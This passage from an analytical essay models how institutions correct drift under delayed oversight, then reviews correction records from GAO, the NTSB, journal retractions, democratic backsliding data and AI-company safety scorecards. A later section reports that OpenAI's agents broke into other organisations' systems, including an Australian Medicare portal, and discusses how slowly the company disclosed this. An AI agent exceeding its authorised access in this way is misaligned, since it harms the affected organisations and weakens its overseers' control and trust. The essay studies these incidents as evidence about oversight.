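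MacAskill's ideas for space also involve a choice between clear and vague triggers. He suggests rules that would take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, or once an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, has begun. Statisticians could determine whether the first condition had been met, after some argument about definitions. For the second, the companies closest to the explosion would have the best evidence of whether it had started, but also the strongest reason to say it hadn't.

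Expiry also suits grants of power better than prohibitions. When a law giving an AI project emergency powers lapses, those powers return to whoever held them before. But if a treaty banning something dangerous can lapse, a single country can end the ban by stalling until it expires. Drafters could put the powers and prohibitions in separate instruments, giving the powers an early expiry date and the prohibitions a scheduled review that leaves them in force until the parties agree on a replacement.

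## How fast and how strong correction must be: a simple model

A review every 12 years may be plenty for an agency that drifts slowly but nearly useless for one that drifts fast. A review's effect also depends on how strongly the overseer corrects the agency and how old the overseer's information is by then. A small model shows how these factors depend on one another. Its numbers are invented, but several of its results hold for any choice of numbers.

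### Steering by old information

In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), the political scientist Karl Deutsch compared governing to steering a ship. The helmsman checks the ship's position against its course, turns the wheel and checks again. *An Analysis of Congressional Process* (Powell, 1985) quotes Deutsch on the four quantities that he thought determined whether this steering works.

| Deutsch's term | Meaning | In the model |
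|---|---|---|
| Load | How far and how fast the target moves, relative to whoever is pursuing it | *d*, the drift per period |
| Lag | The time between receiving information and carrying out the response | *L*, in periods |
| Gain | How much behaviour changes with each corrective step | *k*, the correction strength |
| Lead | How far ahead the pursuer can accurately predict the target's position | None, to begin with |

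Deutsch expected success to fall with load and lag and to rise with lead. He thought more gain would help up to a point and could do harm beyond it.

In Deutsch's model, governments chase a moving target, while a drifting institution moves away from a goal that may be fixed. The same quantities apply because only the relative movement matters. Deutsch measures lag from when the information arrives, but an institution can drift for years before anyone notices, so here lag means the whole time from the start of drift until a correction takes effect.

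### The model

Each period, the institution drifts a little further, and its overseer removes a share of the gap it can see, which is the gap of *L* periods ago:

next gap = current gap + d − k × (gap L periods ago)

For the benefits office that wrongly refuses claims, the gap is the number of claims it refuses in every hundred minus the number it should refuse. A negative gap means it refuses too few. Staff under pressure to close cases raise the gap by one each quarter, so *d* is 1. Head office works from figures that are *L* quarters old and orders a correction equal to a share *k* of the gap they show.

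Correction strength, *k*, must account for the whole correction loop, including the rounds in which nobody acts. If the loop succeeds 22% of the time, as in the earlier example, and removes half of the gap when it does, *k* averages about 0.11.

Suppose the gap eventually settles. It is then the same every period, so drift must add exactly as much as correction removes. That means d = k × gap, or:

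lasting gap = d / k

So an overseer that removes a fixed share of the gap it sees never closes it while drift continues. With *d* at 1 and *k* at 0.1, the office ends up refusing ten claims too many in every hundred, even though head office corrects it every quarter.

The obvious remedy is a larger *k*, but lag limits how large it can be. To see why, follow only *x*, the distance between the gap and its lasting level. The drift then cancels out, leaving:

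next x = current x − k × (x L periods ago)

With a lag of 1 and a *k* of 1, an *x* that has been at 1 for two periods goes on to 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and so on for ever. A stronger correction makes the swings grow, and a weaker one lets them die out. For other lags, mathematicians look for solutions of the form λᵗ, which turns the rule into the equation λᴸ⁺¹ − λᴸ + k = 0. The gap settles only if every solution, including the complex ones, has a size below 1. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, gives the exact condition and credits earlier work by Levin and May and by Kuruklis:

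0 < k < 2 cos(Lπ / (2L + 1))

*PipeMare* (2019), a paper on training neural networks when corrections reach them late, derives the same limit in the form 2 sin(π / (4L + 2)). This form shows more clearly that for long lags the limit is roughly proportional to 1/*L*, so an overseer who takes twice as long to respond can safely correct only about half as hard.

Above a second, stricter limit, Lᴸ / (L + 1)ᴸ⁺¹, the gap overshoots its lasting level before settling. The table gives both limits for *d* = 1.

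| Lag | *k* must stay below | So the lasting gap stays above | Largest *k* with no overshoot | Lasting gap at that *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.15 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 2.9 | 0.08 | 12.2 |

Lag leaves a much larger gap when an overseer can't tolerate any overshoot. At a lag of 2, avoiding overshoot means accepting a gap about four times the theoretical minimum.

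### Overcorrection

Suppose the benefits office starts with no gap, and head office's figures are two quarters old.

| *k* | First high | Next low | Next high | Next low | Lasting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Climbs without swinging | | | | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | −1.4 | 5.2 | −4.4 | Never settles |

The strongest correction looks best at first because its first peak is the lowest. But head office keeps punishing the office for refusals it has already stopped making, until staff approve claims they should refuse. Head office sees this two quarters later and starts punishing wrongful approvals instead. Each correction is a reasonable response to the figures, and anyone who judged head office by its firmness would probably approve of it.

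Close to the limit, a full swing takes about 4L + 2 periods, which is ten quarters in this example. An institution that swings regularly between laxity and severity may therefore have an overseer that corrects too strongly given how old its information is. Adding overseers can make this worse because their strengths add up. Two overseers that each correct at a strength of 0.4 with a lag of 2 would be safe alone, but together they correct at 0.8, as in the bottom row.

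Deutsch's lead can compensate for the lag. In the eighth quarter of the middle row, the latest figure shows a gap of 3, but the true gap is 1.5 because, in the two quarters since that figure was measured, drift has added 2 and corrections already under way have removed 3.5. If head office kept a record of its recent corrections and had a good estimate of the drift, it could work out the present gap. It could then act as if it had no lag, and the limit on *k* would return to 2. Real estimates are never that accurate, but an overseer can at least take into account the corrections it has already ordered before ordering more.

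Engineers can also design a controller that adds up past errors and keeps correcting until, in principle, the lasting gap is gone. But American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* describes how a cruise control of this kind that can't hold 60 going uphill might compensate by doing 80 on the way down. The article's solution is to respond also to how fast the error is changing, which damps the swings. An overseer could do something similar by easing off when the gap is already closing quickly.

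### A faster world

The effect of a lag depends on how fast events move. Suppose an institution drifts by one unit a year and its overseer's information is a year old, so the lag is one period. If events speed up fourfold but reviews take as long as before, the institution drifts by one unit every three months, and the same year of delay is four periods long. The limit on *k* falls from 1 to 0.35, and the smallest possible lasting gap rises from about 1 to about 2.9.

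An overseer who carries on as before does worse than that. Correcting once a year at a strength of 0.5 used to hold the gap at 2. Now the institution drifts by four units between rounds, so the same correction lets the gap settle at 8. If the overseer instead corrects every three months at the same strength, but still with year-old information, the correction crosses the limit and the swings grow. Acting more often does not help much unless the information is also more recent.

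Some research suggests that democracies face this problem. Gros (2017), in *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics*, models a political system that responds to what voters valued about four years earlier. The system is stable as long as voters react mildly to departures from what they want. If their sensitivity exceeds about 11 on the model's scale, the system swings indefinitely, and at 20 each swing lasts about 25 years. Gros estimates that when political delays average four years, instability begins once public opinion shifts on a timescale shorter than about 15 months. When delays average one year, the estimated threshold is about seven months.

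In the model, recovery from a crisis slows as sensitivity rises toward the threshold. It takes about three decades even at a sensitivity of 7.5, well below the threshold. A mix of delays is safer than a single fixed delay. When recent opinion counts for more than old opinion but the average delay is still four years, the system stays stable up to a sensitivity of about 24. That may be a reason to combine quick, rough checks with slow, thorough ones.

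These results depend on a very simplified model of democracy, and Gros accepts that testing it would take much more data. The evidence that opinion is changing faster is also indirect. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) finds that cultural change is accelerating and raises the possibility that political change is too, but people can tire of songs faster without changing their political views faster.

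### Removing the cause of drift

Unlike raising *k*, lowering the drift *d* cannot cause swings, because *d* does not appear in the condition for stability. Halving *d* also halves the lasting gap at any strength and any lag.

Suppose head office corrects with a *k* of 0.3 and a lag of 2, which leaves a gap of 3.3. If managers stop rating staff by the number of claims they close, and drift falls from 1 to 0.25, the gap falls to 0.8. To get the same result by correcting harder, head office would need a *k* of 1.2, almost twice the limit. This comparison supports double-loop correction, though the model doesn't help find the cause of drift.

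### Estimating correction strength from outside

An outsider may be able to estimate *k* without seeing any of the overseer's decisions. Suppose there is no lag and random shocks keep knocking the institution off course. Each period it keeps a share 1 − *k* of its distance from the lasting gap and then receives a new shock. The correlation between one period's gap and the next is therefore:

correlation = 1 − k

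At a *k* of 0.5, half of any shock remains after one period. At 0.1, nine-tenths remains, and the shock takes between six and seven periods to fall by half. Slow recovery is therefore a sign of weak correction. Weak correction also makes the gap more variable, because old shocks accumulate. Lowering *k* from 0.5 to 0.1 roughly quadruples the gap's variance. A negative correlation between one period's gap and the next would mean that *k* is above 1 and the overseer is overshooting every time.

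In practice the estimate is rough. With ten years of quarterly figures and a true *k* of 0.5, it could easily come out anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Lag also distorts it. With a lag of 1 the correlation is 1 / (1 + k), so an outsider who assumed no lag would estimate a true strength of 0.5 as 0.33. Shocks that last several periods, such as a recession, distort it further because they keep the gap open, which looks like slow recovery. *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (2025) notes that such shocks can change both the correlation and the variance with no real change in resilience.

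### What early-warning studies have found

Scientists look for the same pattern, which they call critical slowing down, in lakes, climates and human bodies. As the forces that pull a system back to its usual state weaken, it recovers more slowly, until a small shock can push it into a different state. Rising correlation and variance might be early signs of such a shift.

Published studies may overstate how well such signals work. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) reviewed 229 papers that tried them on real data. About 68% reported success, 3% reported failure, and the rest were mixed or inconclusive. Only 12% of the papers came from the social sciences, and none of those reported a plain failure. Dakos and colleagues advise caution. Journals prefer positive results, and most researchers looked for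 a warning before an event that they already knew had happened.

One of the more convincing social cases comes from the Pueblo societies of the pre-Hispanic American Southwest. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, counted the trees that people there felled for building each year over eight centuries. During that time the societies went through five upheavals in settlement, building and customs. Correlation and variance in the tree counts rose for decades before four of them, a pattern that had about a 0.4% probability of arising by chance. The exception was the last, when the remaining farmers left the region during a severe downturn in the climate. Tree-felling is only a proxy for people's confidence in their way of life, but few other records are long and detailed enough to test the idea. In modern politics,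 Chung, Chew and Lai (2016), in *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion*, detected one irreversible shift in American party support, in 1991, and found signs of slowing down before it.

The same warning sign can precede very different kinds of change. In *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016) compared two neighbouring regions of the Southwest in the thirteenth century. Settlement sizes became more varied in both. At Mesa Verde violence increased and the whole population eventually left, but at Zuni people moved peacefully into large planned towns within about a generation. Public buildings, which the researchers used as a measure of religious and political institutions, became more varied in size before the change only at Mesa Verde. An outsider watching only settlements would have raised the same alarm about Mesa Verde's collapse as about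 what looks like a well-managed reform at Zuni.

Financial markets provide the clearest record of false alarms. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, examined five American and European stock indices and found that variance rose before major crashes but correlation did not. In 115 years of the Dow Jones index, variance gave 16 strong signals, seven of which were false alarms. The other nine came before a crash or a smaller crisis, though one began more than four years before the crash. Guttal and colleagues think the markets were receiving larger shocks rather than recovering more slowly. That fits the simple model, in which larger shocks raise the variance without changing the correlation. Anyone who judges an institution by variance alone could therefore conclude that its overseer is failing when the institution has only had a turbulent year.

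Studies in other fields have also found negative results. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the method could not usefully predict the collapse of honey bee colonies.

Measuring recovery after a known shock is more direct. Riris, Silva and colleagues did this in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024) for 154 prehistoric population downturns in 16 regions, using the number of radiocarbon dates as a proxy for population. Populations that had more frequent downturns were better at withstanding later ones and recovering from them. If institutions work the same way, *k* may grow with practice, and an institution that hasn't had to correct itself for decades may be weaker than its record suggests. But causation could partly run the other way, since a population that recovers quickly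 has time to suffer another downturn.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that everyone agrees on the goal. Suppose a board wants the benefits office to refuse 10% of claims, a minister wants 20%, and they correct the refusal rate with equal strength. Without drift, the rate settles at 15%. Both see a permanent gap of five points and may conclude that they need to push harder. If they do, the rate stays at 15% until their combined strength passes the limit, then starts to swing.

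The model also assumes that staff don't resist. Suppose they learn to hide half of the gap, as schedulers in Phoenix hid waiting times. Head office then corrects only half as much as it should, and the true lasting gap doubles to 2d/k. The reported gap settles at half of that, d/k, the same as before the hiding began, so head office can't tell from its figures that the true gap has doubled.

Finally, the model assumes that a later correction can undo a gap. The benefits office can repay a claimant it wrongly refused, but repayment may not undo the harm if the claimant has lost a home in the meantime. For harm like this, the highest gap matters more than the lasting one, and a stronger response can't prevent all of it. An institution that starts on course drifts to a gap of (*L* + 1) × *d* before the first correction takes effect, however strong that correction is. With *d* at 1, the gap reaches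 2 at a lag of one period and 5 at a lag of four. If a gap of 4 is enough to do permanent damage, the overseer in the faster world will always act too late to prevent it.

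## Measuring correction in real institutions

Some institutions keep records that let an outsider estimate the quantities in the simple model, such as lag and correction strength. A good record would show how long faults went unnoticed, how long the overseer then took to act, what share of the known faults it fixed, and how many of those came back. It would also show whether the correction loop kept working while someone was attacking the overseer, which may be when an institution needs it most.

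| Quantity | What to record | A poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | When the fault began and when someone found it | Number of inspections |
| Time to act | When the overseer heard and when the correction took effect | The date on which managers agreed to act |
| Share fixed | Known faults fixed, grouped by seriousness | Faults "addressed" |
| Recurrence | Fixed faults that return within a set period | Cases closed |
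| Performance under attack | The same figures while the overseer is losing staff, money or access | The overseer's legal powers |

Many published measures describe an institution's structure, such as whether it has an audit committee, a hotline or a board that can dismiss the chief executive. These features are easy to check, and an institution with none of them is probably in trouble. But they don't always work when used. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. A measure of performance would count what a board or hotline has changed.

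### Recommendations that agencies carry out

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It made 1,833 new recommendations in the 2025 financial year, but it cannot force agencies to accept them. Its staff generally check each one's status at least once a year. Until 2024, GAO reported the share of recommendations that agencies had carried out within four years. Its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) uses five years instead.

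| Year of result | Years allowed | Share carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 77% |
| 2021 | 4 | 76% |
| 2022 | 4 | 77% |
| 2023 | 4 | 75% |
| 2024 | 4 | 70% |
| 2025 | 5 | 77% |

GAO explains that it moved from a four-year to a five-year measure because problems have become more complex and often involve several agencies, so recommendations take longer to carry out. That is reasonable, and GAO discloses the change in a note under the table. But the 2024 figure covers recommendations made in 2020 after four years, and the 2025 figure covers the same recommendations after five. The return to 77% therefore reflects an extra year of work rather than a recovery. The table gives no four-year figure for 2021 recommendations, so readers can't tell whether the slowdown continued.

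The two figures give a rough estimate of how quickly agencies complete recommendations. If 30% were still outstanding after four years, agencies had been completing about 26% of the remainder each year, since 0.74⁴ is about 0.30. In the fifth year they completed 7 of the remaining 30 percentage points, or 23%. At 26% a year, half of a batch is finished after about 2.3 years, and a tenth is still outstanding after more than seven. Some recommendations take even longer. In 2016 GAO recommended minimum opening hours for the call centres that serve student borrowers, and the Department of Education introduced them in October 2024. That recommendation counts as a failure under the four-year measure, but GAO lists it among its achievements for 2025.

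A completion rate counts every recommendation equally, so easy ones can inflate it. In 2020 GAO advised the federal disaster agency to explain in a guide how to report fraud, and the agency had done so by January 2025. GAO also recommended a plan for overseeing pandemic loans to small businesses, and credits the resulting checks with saving $16.6 billion, about a quarter of all the financial benefits it recorded in 2025. An auditor with a completion target, such as GAO's 80%, has a reason to recommend things agencies will find easy, though nothing in the report shows that GAO does this.

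Tracking important recommendations separately would help, but a fair comparison would need to label them on the day GAO makes them. Legis1 contrasts the 77% rate with NASA's lack of progress over a year on four recommendations that GAO had marked as priorities. GAO gives that label only to recommendations that agencies have not yet carried out, so a list of them will always make agencies look slow to act.

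Counting partially addressed recommendations also raises a score. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that by March 2026 Congress and agencies had "fully or partially addressed" about 77% of its recommendations on duplicated programmes and cost savings, and had fully addressed 72%. These figures cover recommendations made since 2011 and set no deadline for addressing them, so the 77% here is a different measure from the 77% in the table.

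GAO also makes recommendations to Congress. FedManager's *GAO* reports more than 1,150 since 2000, with nearly a quarter unresolved in April 2026. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* counted 277 open in February 2026 and found that bills already introduced would at least partly address 103 of them. Introducing a bill is easy, though, and no one had introduced one to address the other 174.

### How long problems stay on a list

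Since 1990 GAO has also kept a High-Risk List of government operations that are especially vulnerable to waste, fraud or mismanagement, or that need transforming. It updates the list about every two years. An area comes off the list only if it meets GAO's criteria for leadership, capacity, an action plan, monitoring and demonstrated progress. An agency can meet most of these criteria by having the right structure, but it has to change something to demonstrate progress.

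The 2025 edition of GAO's *High-Risk Series* lists 38 areas and gives the history of 29 that have left the list. The areas that left are disproportionately the ones that were quick to fix, so looking only at them gives a misleading estimate of about six years to solve a high-risk problem. Survival analysis, which researchers also used on constitutions, accounts for this bias and gives a very different estimate when applied to the dates in GAO's tables.

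| Areas counted | Number | Median years on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 29 | 6 |
| Still listed in 2025 | 38 | 17 so far |
| All, allowing for unfinished cases | 67 | About 24 |

The last figure is higher than the other two because an area that has already been on the list for 17 years will stay longer than that. It is only approximate, since few areas have been tracked for that long and GAO has split or merged some of them. The estimate for the early years is firmer, and suggests that only about a quarter of areas leave within six years. Some of those left for reasons other than good management, including three national censuses and the Year 2000 computer problem, which were going to end anyway.

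The same tables give a rough measure of recurrence. GAO removed the government's pension insurer from the list in 1995, but the insurer's programmes later spent another 20 years on it, until 2023. GAO removed the Postal Service in 2007 and listed it again in 2009 because of its finances. It removed the Defense Department's security clearances in 2011, then listed clearances across the whole government in 2018. Three of the 29 removals were therefore followed by a return to the list, though not always for the same problem.

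Agencies can also complete most of GAO's recommendations without solving the underlying problem. Since 2010 GAO has made 4,387 recommendations on cybersecurity and closed 83% of them, either because agencies carried them out or for other reasons. Yet cybersecurity has been on GAO's High-Risk List since 1997. In computer procurement, about three-quarters of 1,881 recommendations were closed by January 2025, but GAO judged that the area had got worse since 2023. Agencies may be doing most of what GAO asks while the threats grow faster, as in the model when drift speeds up and correction doesn't.

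### Advice after accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and, like GAO, can only recommend changes. It keeps a public database with the status of every recommendation and the letters about it. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) cites a former NTSB executive's finding that recipients accepted and carried out more than 80% of the nearly 9,000 recommendations made between 1967 and 1995.

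NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* shows a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% in every year from 1988 to 2008. A rate that steady is probably cumulative since 1967, so a bad year would barely show in it. For example, if recipients had accepted 82% of 10,000 recommendations and then accepted only 60% of the next 400, the cumulative rate would fall by less than one percentage point.

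Some individual regulators appear to do worse. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, made with journalists at Indiana University, examined 25 years of recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration. The NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of them because the response was unacceptable, or had replaced them with new ones after a later crash. The replaced recommendations are especially useful as a measure because they suggest that the danger persisted after the first warning. For railways, *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports that, by a journalism centre's count, the regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. These figures don't necessarily contradict the 80%, which covers hundreds of recipients, including companies and states. But that average is a poor guide to how the regulator responsible for a given danger responds.

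The NTSB's completion rate can also make correction look weaker than it is, since some organizations fix a problem before the board recommends anything. After a light rail vehicle hit the end of the track in Norristown, Pennsylvania, in May 2025, the operator cut the speed limit on the approach to stations where the track ends from 15 to 5 miles per hour during the investigation. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* counts 356 such safety actions that year, compared with 131 new recommendations. Because the completion rate leaves out problems that are solved early, the recommendations it covers will tend to be the difficult ones.

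Timeliness is the weakest part of the record. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* says that closing a recommendation usually takes several years, and Roggow describes research that found no standard for how quickly recipients should act. NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* reports that in the year to September 2025, staff analysed 121 responses and sent 138 emails or made calls to recipients who had not replied.

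An average response time can hide large differences, even between recommendations that follow the same accident. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB made urgent recommendations in March, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. The NTSB made 50 more when it finished its investigation in January 2026. Six months later, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that many of the safety gaps were no closer to being closed.

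From 1990 to 2023 the NTSB also published a "Most Wanted List" of unresolved safety issues. It has since retired the list and now highlights a few successfully completed recommendations each month. The database still includes the unsuccessful ones, but readers have to search for them.

### Retractions in science

A journal retracts a paper when it is too flawed or dishonest to stand. Both the paper and the retraction are dated, so retractions provide one of the longest records of how long an institution takes to correct itself. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) examined 2,047 retracted biomedical papers and found an average delay of about 33 months between publication and retraction. The average was about 50 months for papers published in or before 2002 and about 24 months for later ones.

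Journals may have become faster, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement. The study's data end in 2012, so they include a paper from 2009 only if its journal retracted it within about three years, while a paper from 1990 could be included even if its retraction took two decades. *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism, and a 2009 paper retracted that slowly would be missing from the data. A fair comparison would use the share of each year's papers that journals retracted within, say, three years.

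The number of retractions is just as hard to interpret. It passed 10,000 in 2023, according to *Nature*, and more than 8,000 of those came from one publisher, Hindawi, which was withdrawing papers from corrupted special issues. The retractions corrected the record, but they were also evidence of how many bad papers had been published.

Researchers may keep relying on a paper after it is retracted. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied about 13,000 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction. Only 5.4% of the passages acknowledged the retraction. The journals' records showed the corrections as complete, but many researchers who cited the papers either didn't know about the retraction or didn't mention it.

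### Countries that turned back from autocracy

Leaders who move a country towards autocracy usually weaken its courts, press and election officials, so these cases help show how correction works when the overseers are under attack. The largest source of data is V-Dem, a research project that asks thousands of experts to rate countries. It records an episode of autocratisation when a country's score on its electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by at least 0.1 in total over a sustained period.

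*How Democracies Prevail* (Boese and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of resilience: avoiding a serious decline altogether, and stopping one before democracy breaks down. Most democracies avoided a serious decline in most years, but once one had begun, only about one in five avoided a breakdown. Democracies with strong courts did better. This fits the idea that independent overseers matter, although courts may also be strong where leaders are less inclined to attack them.

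*When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Nord and colleagues, 2025) reports more hopeful results. It counts 102 "U-turns" between 1900 and 2023, in which a country started to become more democratic again soon after a decline. About 52% of all declines became U-turns, as did 73% of declines in the last 30 years. In 90% of U-turns, democracy returned to its earlier level or rose above it.

The two results are compatible because a country that loses its democracy and regains it counts as a failure in the first study and a success in the second. The second study also includes autocracies that became harsher and then relaxed. Institutions face a similar distinction between stopping drift in time and repairing the damage afterwards.

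Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr dispute how long the recoveries last. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), they used V-Dem's data to follow countries after their U-turns and found that nearly 90% of the recoveries since 1994 were short-lived, with decline typically resuming within about five years. The dispute is mostly about how long to follow a country before judging its recovery. A country that regains its old score but loses it four years later has made a full U-turn under the shorter test, but not a lasting correction under the longer one. The longer test seems better for judging correction capacity, since the last step of the loop is that the change lasts, but it can't yet be used to classify the most recent recoveries, such as Brazil's.

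Expert ratings of democracy are disputed. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show little global decline in democracy over the past decade, and that experts may have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers replied that such indicators miss much of what leaders now do to weaken democracy. If raters' moods affect their scores, some recorded declines and recoveries may partly reflect those moods rather than changes in institutions.

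### Scorecards for AI companies

Several organisations grade AI companies on safety. The best-known scorecard is probably the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five were in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is at least as capable as people.

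SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the maturity of AI companies' risk management. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose about their models. Its average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies that disclose little.

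These scorecards mostly rate documents. The Safety Index includes some results from tests of model behavior, but much of its evidence comes from published policies and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A company can earn a good grade for a careful framework whether or not anyone follows it. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 and promised regular risk reports, a rater could have marked it down for commitments and up for disclosure that same day, before its conduct had changed.

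*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring conduct, because it checks what 16 companies had publicly done to keep promises they made in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. But the researchers could credit only what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures private.

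None of these scorecards focuses on how long a company takes to notice a failure, tell the people affected and fix the cause. OpenAI had some of the best grades in 2025, and in 2026 its agents broke into other organisations' systems. This suggests that a good grade for risk management is weak evidence about how a company performs when something goes wrong. It doesn't prove the grades wrong, since companies with worse grades may have had worse incidents and not disclosed them.

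### How long OpenAI took to tell people

OpenAI's 2026 disclosures contain some of the missing data. In June, one of the company's agents breached an Australian portal for Medicare data, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Going by the months alone, the delay was between 63 days (30 June to 1 September) and 121 days (1 June to 30 September).

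The delay includes the time OpenAI took to discover what its agent had done and the time it then took to report it. If discovery took most of the delay, OpenAI needs better monitoring, but if it knew within days and waited, the failure was in reporting. To measure the two parts separately, a company would have to publish when each event happened, when it noticed, when it told the victim and when it removed the cause.

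Disclosure laws usually measure only part of this. European data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, and California's SB 53 gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, a term that may not cover a breach with minor effects. Both deadlines run from when the organisation discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly can meet every deadline while reporting incidents months after they happened.

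By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The agents may have behaved better after June, but if OpenAI takes three or four months to find, investigate and publish a case, most cases from August and September would still have been missing in October. Counts of recent retractions have the same problem. Outsiders will be able to judge the trend only after OpenAI has had as long to disclose cases from the later months as it had for those from May and June.

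Counting disclosures also puts open companies at a disadvantage, since a company that published 19 cases seems worse than one that never looked for any. A fairer scorecard would add points for finding and publishing an incident quickly, and deduct points for any incident that outsiders discovered first.

### Faults that nobody has counted

All of these records start when someone notices a fault. In January 2024, two gas leak explosions three days apart destroyed houses in Jackson, Mississippi. Over the next 15 months, the gas company found 2,206 underground leaks within the city limits and reported that it had repaired them all. The share of known leaks repaired would therefore be 100%. That share might also have been high before the explosions, because nobody had counted most of the leaks.

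The most direct way to learn how much monitors miss is to plant faults. In 2015 undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests, according to ABC News. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which 607 reviewers for a medical journal received papers with nine major errors inserted. The reviewers caught an average of 2.6 of the nine in the first paper, and training helped only slightly. Studies of time to retraction can't measure such misses, because journals can't retract a paper for an error that nobody has noticed.

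### When the score becomes a target

Publishing a score can corrupt it, as targets corrupted the reported waiting times in Phoenix. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue that enough pressure corrupts every measure, so it isn't enough to keep replacing bad tests with better ones. They want institutions to oversee the measures.

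Volkswagen engineers cheated on emissions tests by writing software that recognised a test and made the car run more cleanly until it was over. With the Hubble Space Telescope, the measuring instrument was faulty, but nobody cheated. The telescope's main mirror had the wrong shape by about two microns, but it passed its tests because the testing equipment was badly calibrated and nobody had made an effective independent check. NASA found out when the first pictures from orbit were blurred.

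Gasser and colleagues propose that regulators, auditors or standards bodies regularly review whether each measure still tracks what it is supposed to. Warning signs include scores that suddenly approach the maximum, competitors whose scores become nearly identical, and test results that improve while results in the world don't. They recommend using evaluators with different incentives, so that one interest can't capture them all, and several measures that constrain one another instead of a single total. They also propose that every major evaluation framework expire unless someone shows that it still works. They describe this approach as double-loop learning.

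The proposal addresses a real gap, but revising measures creates new problems. Each change breaks comparisons with earlier years, as happened when GAO moved to five years and when the transparency index changed its indicators. An institution could also let an embarrassing measure expire and present that as learning. Whoever reviews the measures needs a measure of their own success, which could also decay. Gasser and colleagues admit that no institution for governing AI can carry out the proposal yet, and they leave the design of one that could to further research.

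They may also be too pessimistic about measures. Gujarat's new system kept auditors fairly honest even though everyone knew the readings mattered. A measure probably stays reliable longer when gaming it is harder than doing the work it measures.

### A scorecard for an imaginary agency

Suppose an agency inspects 10,000 lifts and aims to keep any lift with a dangerous fault from carrying passengers. In its annual report, the agency states that it carried out 180 of its auditors' 200 recommendations, or 90%. It completed 165 of the 170 minor recommendations (97%) but only 15 of the 30 serious ones (50%).

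The state auditor then hires an outside team to run a drill. Over six months the team plants 40 false inspection certificates for lifts that don't exist, so no passenger is at risk. Each has a flaw that a careful reader could catch, such as the signature of an inspector who was on leave that day. Only the team, the auditor and one senior manager know about the drill. A sealed list records what the team planted and when. Everyone involved has agreed in advance that no employee will be punished for missing a certificate.

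The team plants half of the certificates under ordinary conditions. For the other half, it imitates an attack on the overseer by cutting off the agency's internal audit office from the main database and having the senior manager ask staff to leave awkward matters until after the budget. Six months after each correction, the team repeats the same trick to see whether it still works.

| | Ordinary conditions | Under pressure | Total |
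|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Noticed | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| Reported to the board | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| Corrected | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Blocked when tried again | 9 | 3 | 12 |

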